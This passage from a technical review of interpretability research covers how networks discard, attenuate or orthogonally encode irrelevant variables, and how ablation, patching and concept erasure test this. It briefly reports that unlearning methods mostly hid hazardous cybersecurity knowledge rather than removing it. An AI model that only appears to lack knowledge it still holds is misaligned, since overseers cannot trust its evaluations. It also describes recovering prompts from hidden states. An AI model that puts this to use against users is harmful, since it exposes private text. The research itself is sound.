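| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 19% | 26% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.85 | 0.002 | 21% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 14% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 20% | 56% |

At least half the units were silent for some classes and active for others. A unit that is silent for a class carries no information about the differences between images of that class, though the units that stay active may still encode them.

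Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also examined which units varied together within each class. They split each class's images into two random halves and compared a summary of the correlations in each. The mismatch between the halves grew by a factor of 14 to 242 over training. Correlations don't depend on the size of the variation, so uniform shrinking would have left them unchanged. The variation left after collapse therefore apparently differs from the original in pattern as well as size. Silent units explain only part of the effect, and the experiments don't establish its cause.

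### Rich and lazy learning

Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the size of the initial weights should affect how much a network discards. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) varied this size in a small nonlinear network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The input was an image of a blob, plus a signal for one of two contexts. The network had to classify the blob by its horizontal position in the first context and by its vertical position in the second.

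With large initial weights (a scale of 3.0), the hidden weights changed little in training. The random hidden layer already contained enough combinations of the inputs, so most of the learning could happen in the output weights. Researchers call this lazy learning. With small initial weights (a scale of 0.01), the hidden layer had to change substantially, which they call rich learning.

Suppose a unit starts with equal weights for both positions, and training adds 1 to the weight for the relevant one. If the initial weights are 0.01, the unit ends with 1.01 and 0.01, so it responds about 100 times more strongly to the relevant position. If the initial weights are 3, it ends with 4 and 3, so the irrelevant position still has a strong effect.

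In lazy networks, the hidden-layer representations formed a grid that preserved both positions in both contexts. In rich networks, the grid shrank along whichever position was irrelevant in the current context, leaving two elongated shapes, one for each context, with their long axes perpendicular to each other.

The "orthogonal representations" of the title therefore involve both discarding and orthogonal coding. The network attenuates the irrelevant variable within each context and codes the two contexts' relevant variables in perpendicular directions. Measuring only one context would suggest discarding, while comparing the two would suggest orthogonal coding.

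Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster. Their hidden layers would presumably be more useful for a new question about the same images. Rich networks coped better with noisy inputs and needed only three principal components of their hidden activity to perform at their best, compared with eight for lazy networks.

Flesch and colleagues found signs of the rich pattern in people who judged pictures of trees by either branch density or leaf density. In brain scans, a linear classifier could read whichever density was currently irrelevant from early visual cortex, but not reliably from the frontal and parietal areas they tested. They also reanalysed the recordings from Mante and colleagues' two monkeys. One monkey's activity fitted the rich pattern well, while the other's mostly reflected a single stimulus feature.

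### Noise and the cost of activity

Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, asked when it is worth representing an irrelevant stimulus. They trained 50-unit recurrent networks on a task that monkeys had also learned. A colour appeared on the screen and stayed there when a shape appeared. The combination determined whether a reward followed.

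The shape could also be thick or thin, but Stroud and colleagues call its width statically irrelevant because it never mattered. Colour was dynamically irrelevant, because the network could ignore it until the shape appeared but needed it after that. So the network could delete width, like the flankers in Jaffe and colleagues' task, but colour had to remain available, either in the network's activity or in the input.

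The researchers varied the amount of random noise in each unit and a penalty on the sum of the squared activities, which stands in for the energy that neurons use. They then trained linear decoders on the activity.

| Noise | Penalty on activity | Colour before the shape appears | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy to decode | Easy to decode |
| High | Low | Easy to decode | Hard to decode |
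| Medium | Medium | Weak, but above chance | Hard to decode |

All three kinds of network performed the task well, so the task alone didn't determine what they represented. Width was easy to decode only when both noise and penalty were low, whereas early colour remained easy to decode if either noise or penalty was at its lowest. Width was never easier to decode than early colour, whatever the combination of noise and penalty.

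The toy layer suggests why noise and an activity penalty have different effects. Let a = b = 1 and θ = 60°, and let the next layer read s by projecting onto u. When s and n have opposite signs, the signal is 0.5. With noise of 0.1 the answer is almost never wrong, but with noise of 0.5 it is wrong 16 per cent of the time. Either deleting n or rotating it to 90° reduces the errors to 2 per cent, so noise alone favours neither discarding nor orthogonal coding. A penalty on squared activity favours discarding, because n adds b² to the penalty at any angle. Noise did reduce width coding in Stroud and colleagues' networks, but all of those networks were also trained with some activity penalty.

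As the monkeys learned, activity recorded in their prefrontal cortex changed towards the pattern in the bottom row. Stroud and colleagues also identified a way their networks could suppress colour temporarily. Each unit passes its internal state x through a ReLU, so if x is −1 for blue and −2 for green, the output is zero for both. A decoder that reads only the outputs could not tell the colours apart, although the network's internal state still distinguishes them. The journal eLife rates the study as valuable but its evidence as incomplete.

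### A bottleneck between brain areas

A variable can also be relevant in one part of a network and irrelevant in the next. In *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied monkeys that judged the main colour of a checkerboard and reached for the target of the same colour. The targets' positions varied, so the monkeys needed the colour to choose a direction, but not to make the movement once they had chosen. Prefrontal cortex represented both the colour and the chosen direction, while premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, represented the direction but contained very little information about colour.

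A recurrent network with several connected areas developed the same difference when trained on the task. Its first area coded colour and choice in partly orthogonal directions. The connections to the next area were aligned with the choice direction and passed on much less of the colour information. Orthogonal coding in one area can therefore let the next area discard one variable while keeping another.

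The name refers to the information bottleneck, but the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the disputed claim that training includes a compression phase. The reviewers judged the main evidence incomplete, so the mechanism is plausible but not yet established as a description of cortex.

### Predictions and tests

These results suggest how several common choices in designing and training a network should change the outcome.

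Training on more tasks should preserve more variables, since each is more likely to be relevant to at least one task. Flesch and colleagues' two-context network fits this, because it kept both positions but attenuated each one when it wasn't needed. Masarczyk and colleagues varied the number of classes instead. In a ResNet-34, the tunnel began at layer 9 after training on three classes from CINIC-10 and at layer 17 after training on all ten. The number of training images had little effect, since a VGG-19 had equally long tunnels on CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10. But adding classes makes more variables relevant, so these experiments don't show that a network keeps more of the variables that remain irrelevant.

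Self-supervised training should also preserve more information, except about properties that the training method varies, such as colour in a network that learns to match recoloured copies of an image. The differences in orientation coding between Mohan and colleagues' transformers show that the objective matters, though not always in the expected way. In contrastive learning, which trains a network to match altered copies, engineers often add a few extra layers during training and remove them afterwards, because the layers before them transfer better to new tasks. This is consistent with the compression results. Wang and colleagues argue that it happens because the last layers collapse most.

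Stronger penalties on activity should favour weakening irrelevant information over keeping it in orthogonal subspaces, and Stroud and colleagues' experiments support this for recurrent networks. In idealised models of neural collapse, penalties on weights should have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained networks with nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and some combinations left clearer traces of the original classes than others. This shows that these settings affect what remains, but testing the prediction about weight penalties would require varying the penalty alone and measuring both the size and the angle of the irrelevant signal.

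Wider layers have room for more perpendicular directions and, by Gawade and colleagues' law, compress less at each step, so we would expect them to keep more information. Masarczyk and colleagues' results don't clearly support this. The table shows the layer at which the tunnel began in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Quarter width | Normal width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
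| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

In three of the four networks, the narrowest version had the shortest tunnel. But the tunnel starts where the classes become easy to separate, so its length doesn't measure how strongly the later layers compress. A wide network could separate the classes early and then compress only slightly at each of many later layers. Measuring the ratio of total variances at each layer for several widths would be a better test of the law.

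Skip (residual) connections should preserve detail that a layer itself discards. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed them from two ResNets, the class probes reached their plateau two layers earlier, and accuracy on unfamiliar images fell more steeply through the tunnel. Similarly, *Layer by layer, module by module* found that in the final layers of vision transformers, probe accuracy on unfamiliar images fell sharply inside the feedforward part of the block but declined less where the skip connection had added earlier activity back in. Yang and colleagues' result also fits, since ResNet and DenseNet have skip connections and VGG doesn't, though these architectures differ in other ways. The ResNet experiment changed only the connections, and its result is at odds with Karami and colleagues' suggestion that skip connections remove low-level features.

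## What can removing or changing a subspace prove?

Skip connections can carry task-irrelevant information into a network's last layers even if those layers don't use it. A probe can't show whether later layers use a variable, so researchers change a layer's activations while the network runs and check whether the network's answers change.

A network can encode a variable along an axis that it hardly needs for its task. Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on Mante and colleagues' colour-or-motion task. Linear regression found two almost perpendicular axes, one that predicted the strength of motion with an R² of 0.77 and one that predicted colour with an R² of 0.76. But removing either axis from the activity at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. Measuring only the angle between the axes would have revealed the orthogonal coding but not how little the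 networks needed it.

Removing the context axis was equally harmless, even though the task can't be done without context information. The input included the context signal at every time step, so the network could presumably get it from there instead. A harmless removal therefore shows that the network doesn't depend on that direction, but the network may still use the variable.

### Removing, swapping and amplifying

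To ablate a direction, a researcher first chooses a unit vector v, such as the direction in which the average activity shifts when n changes. At the chosen layer, the researcher replaces each representation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)·v

and lets the later layers run as usual. For a subspace, the same subtraction covers several perpendicular directions.

Subspace patching swaps activity between inputs instead of removing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure for a language model. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations h_A. Then the researcher runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that prompt's activations, h_B, with

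h_B′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)·v

Only the position along v changes. If the model now answers "Paris", activity along v can affect which city it names.

The toy layer h = a·s·u + b·n·v shows what each explanation predicts. Suppose the next layer reads s by projecting h onto u, and a positive projection means s = +1. The table gives this projection for an input with s = +1 and n = −1, where a = 1 and the researcher changes only n's contribution, b·n·v.

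| How the layer codes n | No change | n removed | n swapped to +1 | n amplified 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted (b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attenuated but overlapping (b = 0.05, 60°) | 0.975 | 1 | 1.025 | −0.25 |
| Orthogonal (b = 1, 90°) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Entangled (b = 1, 60°) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −24 |

With entangled coding, every intervention clearly changes the result, and removing n improves it. With attenuation, removing or swapping n makes almost no difference, but amplifying it produces a wrong answer, which shows that n had little effect only because its signal was small. Deletion and orthogonal coding give identical rows, and no intervention on n can distinguish them by its effect on the answer, so the researcher also has to measure whether n is in the layer at all.

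In practice, researchers can rarely change n's contribution alone. If u and v overlap, ablating v also removes part of s, leaving a·s·sin²θ. When the angle between u and v is 30°, only a quarter of the signal for s remains. The network may then make more mistakes because the ablation damaged s, even though it never needed n.

### Erasing a concept

The goal of concept erasure is to remove everything a linear decoder could use to predict n while changing the representation as little as possible. In iterative null-space projection, the researcher trains a linear probe for n, removes the direction of the probe's weights from the representation, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until the probes do no better than chance.

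This can destroy much more than the targeted information. In the toy layer with a = b = 1, an angle of 30° and no noise, the first probe's weights are perpendicular to u, which cancels s. Ablating that direction leaves (s + 0.87n)·u, from which a linear regression can still predict n with an R² of 0.43. The second round then removes u, which erases s as well.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It relies on the fact that a linear decoder can't predict n better than a constant guess if n has zero covariance with every unit. Among linear edits that achieve this, plus a possible constant shift, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

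h′ = h − Σ^(1/2)·P·Σ^(−1/2)·(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activity and Σ is its covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the activity, so it varies equally in every direction. P then picks out the direction in which the whitened activity varies with n, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening. If n has two values, LEACE removes at most one direction from the whitened activity. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary ablation of a single direction is the special case of LEACE in which the activity is centred and whitened to begin with.

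In the toy layer, the formula estimates n with the best linear decoder and subtracts the estimate along v. Without noise the estimate is exact, so LEACE removes b·n·v and leaves a·s·u unchanged, even when u and v are only 30° apart. A second version in *LEACE* subtracts whatever a regression on n predicts, which requires the true value of n for each input, while the main version needs these values only for fitting.

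Linear erasure can leave n in the layer. In (s, s·n), n has no covariance with either number, so LEACE changes nothing. But among inputs with s = +1, the second number equals n. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over all inputs from erasure within each value of the task variable. It also notes that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above the other when their averages are equal.

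The opposite mistake can occur when s and n are correlated. If they agree in 90 per cent of inputs, n has a covariance of 0.8 with the first number of (s, 0), even though the layer has deleted n. LEACE then removes that number, and the network's answers fall to chance. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on n. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, but it can't help here because it would have to both keep and remove the same direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and, at the same time, a projection of limited rank to prevent that recovery. All of these methods still require stimuli in which s and n vary independently.

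A change in a model's answers doesn't prove that information is gone, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined language models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Units, rotated subspaces and linear subspaces

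If ablating a subspace makes a network worse at task A but not at task B, the subspace may serve only task A, or task A may be more fragile. Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs A but not B and another does the reverse.

Saha and colleagues apply this criterion to networks. They learn a matrix Q that turns a representation h into z = Q·h, and divide the numbers in z into a block for each task and a leftover block. To ablate a block, they set it to zero and convert the result back with Q⁻¹. They compare three kinds of Q, each more flexible than the last:

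- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space, so the subspaces may be at any angle. Saha and colleagues limit its condition number, which is the most it stretches any direction divided by the least.

The double dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. In the colour-or-motion networks, average accuracy before ablation was 87.2 per cent on both motion and colour. Ablating the motion block cut accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 per cent on colour. Ablating the colour block cut it to 55.8 per cent on colour and 84.6 per cent on motion. The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended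 drop is 3.6 points, which gives a score of about 0.28.

The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. The two tasks compared here are responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives the scores for two activation functions. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

| Type of separation | Softplus | Tanh |
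|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, some subspaces served one task without also serving the other, but no group of units did. Searching for a better grouping of units raised the score only to 0.08. Allowing any invertible matrix, rather than only orthogonal ones, lowered the score slightly, from 0.73 to 0.70. This fall must come from imperfect fitting or from the test trials, because every orthogonal matrix is also invertible.

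Flexibility alone doesn't produce these scores. When two tasks shared most of their computation, the best linear subspaces scored 0.05. In the colour-or-motion networks, learned matrices averaged 0.26, compared with 0.01 when Saha and colleagues shuffled the targets and 0.001 for random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts.

Those colour-or-motion networks matter for the orthogonal explanation because their scores were near zero for groups of units and for orthogonal subspaces of every size tested. Only general linear subspaces separated the two functions. The networks did not need the nearly perpendicular axes that predicted colour and motion, and the subspaces they did need could be separated only at non-perpendicular angles.

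But a high score doesn't measure the angle between two variables. Suppose u and v are 30° apart in the toy layer, with a = b = 1, and later layers read s along u and n along v. Ablating u leaves s at chance and n readable, while ablating the direction perpendicular to u does the reverse. This strongly entangled layer passes even the orthogonal test. The general linear test is looser still, since a condition number of 3.7 can separate directions 30° apart, and one of 10,000 could separate directions only 0.01° apart. Some of the matrices that Saha and colleagues fitted to vision models had condition numbers of about that size, though most were far lower and the separation didn't depend on the extreme ones.

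### Evidence from retrieval, and what was left over

Saha and colleagues' experiments on vision and language models mainly tested retrieval, although in the abstract they describe content and style in the vision models, and syntax and meaning in the language models, as separating under ablation. For the vision models, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles. They trained Q to put features shared by pictures of the same scene in the first block and features shared by pictures in the same style in the second. Then they looked up each picture's nearest neighbours within each block.

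In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours with the same style were 16.1 times as common in the style block as in the content block when Q could be any invertible matrix. The ratio fell to 7.2 when Q had to be orthogonal and 1.1 when it had to be a permutation. A ratio of 1 means no separation. ResNets were an exception because their style retrieval was weak for every kind of Q. When only the single nearest neighbour was counted in the language model GPT-2 XL, general linear subspaces showed a large advantage for the intended property, for both syntax and meaning, but groups of units showed none.

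Retrieval shows that both kinds of information are present and separable within a layer, but it doesn't show that object recognition depends on the content subspace and not on the style subspace. Saha and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment to test this, in which they would remove the content subspace and check whether the model can still judge texture.

In one test of the leftover block, they trained Q to separate an image's content from its broader category, without giving it any information about style. Style was easiest to retrieve from the leftover block, where 44.9 per cent of lookups among the ten nearest neighbours succeeded, compared with 33.1 per cent in the content block and 34.6 per cent in the category block. We would expect this if the network keeps a variable that neither target needs, but the other two blocks clearly also contained much of the style information.

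In the colour-or-motion networks, ablating the leftover block cut accuracy on both tasks from about 87 to 72 per cent. Saha and colleagues infer that the block contains shared or redundant task information. Some of the drop could also come from general damage, because the ablation sets a large part of the activity to zero at every time step.

### Do most neurons have one role?

Saha and colleagues describe mixed responses in individual units as widespread in transformers. Two groups recently reached a more favourable view of the neurons in language models (here, the hidden units in feedforward, or MLP, layers).

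In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron could have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how strictly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

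Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that each neuron has only one role. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

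In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They report that most neurons have one causal role, or one that far outweighs the others, but that some do have several. In a forum reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but the number of neurons was larger, rising from about 14,000 to 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. This challenges the idea that computation in large models involves few neurons, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has one job.

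The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different units. Saha and colleagues analysed the output of a late transformer layer, averaged over the words of a sentence. Each feedforward neuron adds a fixed vector to that layer's output, usually across many coordinates, so the coordinates can be mixed even if every neuron that writes to them has a single role. The pictures also differ in how broad a function they consider. A neuron with the simple role of adding "John" may contribute to both the grammar and the meaning of a sentence, so ablating it could affect both. Finally, unit-level separation failed most clearly in small tanh networks, while the softplus networks did have specialised units.

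Researchers still disagree about whether they need to rotate or otherwise transform a language model's activity before they can understand it. A direct test would be to ablate groups of feedforward neurons and measure the double dissociation between two functions, such as syntax and meaning. Even if every neuron had only one role, that wouldn't show whether the network keeps or discards task-irrelevant information, because preserving it might or might not be one of those roles.

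### Patching through an inactive pathway

A patch can change an answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that turns a number x into three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Normally, x reaches the output only through the third unit. They call the first unit causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call the second dormant because it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

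Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third unit unchanged. The hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as the output for x = 5. The patch has used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit. Patching the whole plane of the first two units would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1, so patching a subspace can change the output more than patching a larger subspace that contains it.

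This matters for orthogonal coding because an irrelevant variable kept in a subspace that later layers don't use is encoded along a disconnected direction. A search for the most effective patch can combine that direction with a dormant one, making it look as though the network uses the variable.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used gradient descent to find two directions that seem to encode which name came first. One was in a feedforward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the other was in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The connected part of a direction is what remains after removing the component that the following weights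 ignore.

| What the patch changes | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers that switch to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the feedforward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the average preference reversed. The direction in the feedforward layer loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the entire layer has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check.

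Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and argue that real representations will normally have some component that later weights ignore. They also argue that the check rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, for example, the faithful direction is (0, 0, 1), but they calculate that patching along its connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5.

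That calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes, but so does the misleading one. The network has only one output, so the connected part of every direction lies along the same line, and the check can't distinguish them. The example is too small to support either side's view of the check. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the example's labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction the faithful one.

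The objection about GPT-2 is stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that the model gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, so a search that produced a patch switching only 4.2 per cent of answers found hardly anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by about half could matter. On their account, the patch works through activity that is otherwise nearly absent. Wu and colleagues consider the evidence for such effects in real language models weak, and attribute them to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. On either account, the patch is poor evidence that the network normally uses the variable in that layer.

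### Damage from unnatural activations

Interventions can also cause errors by producing activity unlike any that later layers received in training. Suppose that activity along v averages 5 and n moves it up or down by 1. Setting the activity to zero changes it by 4 or 6, which might cause errors even if n is irrelevant. Replacing it with the average removes n equally well and changes it by only 1.

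Amplification carries more risk because many transformers rescale each representation to a standard size before the next calculation. In the orthogonal row of the first table, a fiftyfold increase in n reduces s from 71 per cent of the representation's length to 2 per cent. Rescaling would then shrink s almost to nothing, and the network could fail even though the two directions are perpendicular. The results are easier to interpret if the increase starts small and grows in steps.

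Patching helps keep activity realistic by using values from real inputs, but the combination of values may still be unnatural. In the three-unit network, even the faithful patch gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces. Each unit still has a value it could normally take, whereas the misleading patch sets the second unit to 2 when it is 0 for every input. A useful control is therefore to compare activity before and after the patch along the directions that affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2, the feedforward layer's contribution moved well outside its normal range.

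Ablating a random subspace is another common control, but it often removes too little variance. A random 15-dimensional subspace of a 256-unit layer contains about 6 per cent of the variance on average, while the subspace under test may contain far more. A fairer control removes the same amount of variance as the test does. The double dissociation also helps rule out general damage, which would normally impair both tasks.

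Other components can also hide the damage from an ablation by compensating for it. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which normally inactive backup components took over when researchers ablated part of a language model, so the answers changed less than the ablated part's usual role would suggest. Measuring how later layers respond, as well as the final answer, can reveal this compensation.

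## Do language models lose the wording of a prompt in deeper layers?

Language models seem to weaken or re-encode the wording of a prompt in deeper layers rather than delete it. In exact arithmetic, the activations of any layer almost certainly identify the whole prompt, and researchers have recovered short prompts word for word from the last layer. But linear probes generally recover individual words less accurately from deeper layers than from the earliest ones.

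### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feedforward part, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

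new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

This running vector is the residual stream, and much of the literature follows the account of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A position's state at a given layer is the value of the residual stream at that position after that layer.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information stays there unless something cancels it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that layers in two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces, which later layers read. Separate subspaces let a model carry several features at once, though the subspaces need not be orthogonal.

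A layer can erase a message by adding its negative to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noted that a model has many more units than the stream has dimensions, and speculated that some components free up space by clearing old content. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines this behaviour in a four-layer model, where one component writes a direction, later components use it, and a clean-up component then writes the direction's negative. For example, if an early layer adds 2v and a later one adds −1.9v, only 0.1v is left, a twentieth of the original. Adding −2v would clear the direction, but copies of the message could survive in other directions or at other positions.

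Erasure can mislead researchers who estimate how much each component contributes to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the residual stream as the sum of all the components' outputs, so each output seems to show its component's direct effect. If a later component cancels an earlier one's output, the earlier component can appear to have a large effect on the answer even though the two together have none.

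### Which words are irrelevant?

The background colour never mattered in the digit-naming networks, but in language any earlier word may matter to a later prediction, so irrelevance is harder to define. A name in the first sentence of a story may be useless for hundreds of tokens and then be the next word. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) point out that a token's state both helps to predict the output at its own position and supplies information to other positions. The last layer's output has only the first role, because no later layer reads it.

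A position that has lost information about a word can also regain it, because attention can copy it from another position. The data processing inequality allows this because it applies to all the positions in a layer together. If a word becomes unreadable at one position, the layer as a whole may still contain it.

### Different prompts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers are almost always injective, meaning that every possible prompt produces a different final state at its last position. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth activation functions and initial weights from a continuous random distribution. Under these assumptions, the result holds with probability one after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes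 between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series gives its exact value. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.

One set of weights that gives the two prompts different states is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that pass the last token's vector and position straight through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore make the two states identical with probability zero. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any two of them share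 a state is also zero.

The last part of the proof shows that training won't move the weights onto a collision. A gradient step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Except on a set of weights with zero volume, this step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after training, so the chance of landing exactly on a collision is still zero.

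We can see the idea in a single unit that computes w₁s + w₂n, where s and n are each ±1. Two of the four possible inputs give the same output only if w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0, w₁ = w₂ or w₁ = −w₂. These conditions define four lines in the plane of possible weights, and randomly chosen weights almost never fall on one of them.

A person can still build collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding or activation functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU. It covers training by plain gradient descent, on the whole dataset or in batches, but developers usually train large models with a more elaborate rule.

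Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, which they defined as any distance below 0.000001. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
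|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that most tokens' states also become much longer in later layers. Unless we divide the distances by these lengths, we can't tell whether deeper layers separate prompts better in relative terms.

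In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For Gemma3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. Rounding the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits didn't produce collisions either, though that is different from rounding the states.

### Recovering the prompt

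The same work includes an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its states. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on candidates for that token and keeps the one that reproduces the first state. It then adds candidates for the second token, keeps the one that reproduces the second state, and continues to the end of the prompt.

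With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, so it usually needs far fewer. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's states, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Each prompt was 20 tokens long, and some were random strings. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour.

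Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 Small. They also had the model's weights and the states at every position, in this case from the last layer. For each position, they started from an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model's state matched the target. They then looked up the real tokens nearest to that vector and tested them one by one. All their prompts had ten tokens.

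| Steps per token | Most candidates tested per token | Text | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10.0% of 100 |
| 600 | 100 | Web pages | 35.0% of 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 66.9% of 450 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 97.5% of 200 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9 to 97.5 per cent to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. Both changes seem to have helped, since 2,000 steps were enough to recover about 84 per cent of prompts in a separate test with 2,000 candidates.

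The newer method's failures came from its search rather than from missing information. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all 100, while the most thorough version of the newer method recovered 96. Common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma were the hardest to recover, because their initial vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier, which is bad for privacy because they are often the sensitive parts of a text. An attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed, because the mismatch jumps at the first wrong token and stays high.

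### What the last state alone contains

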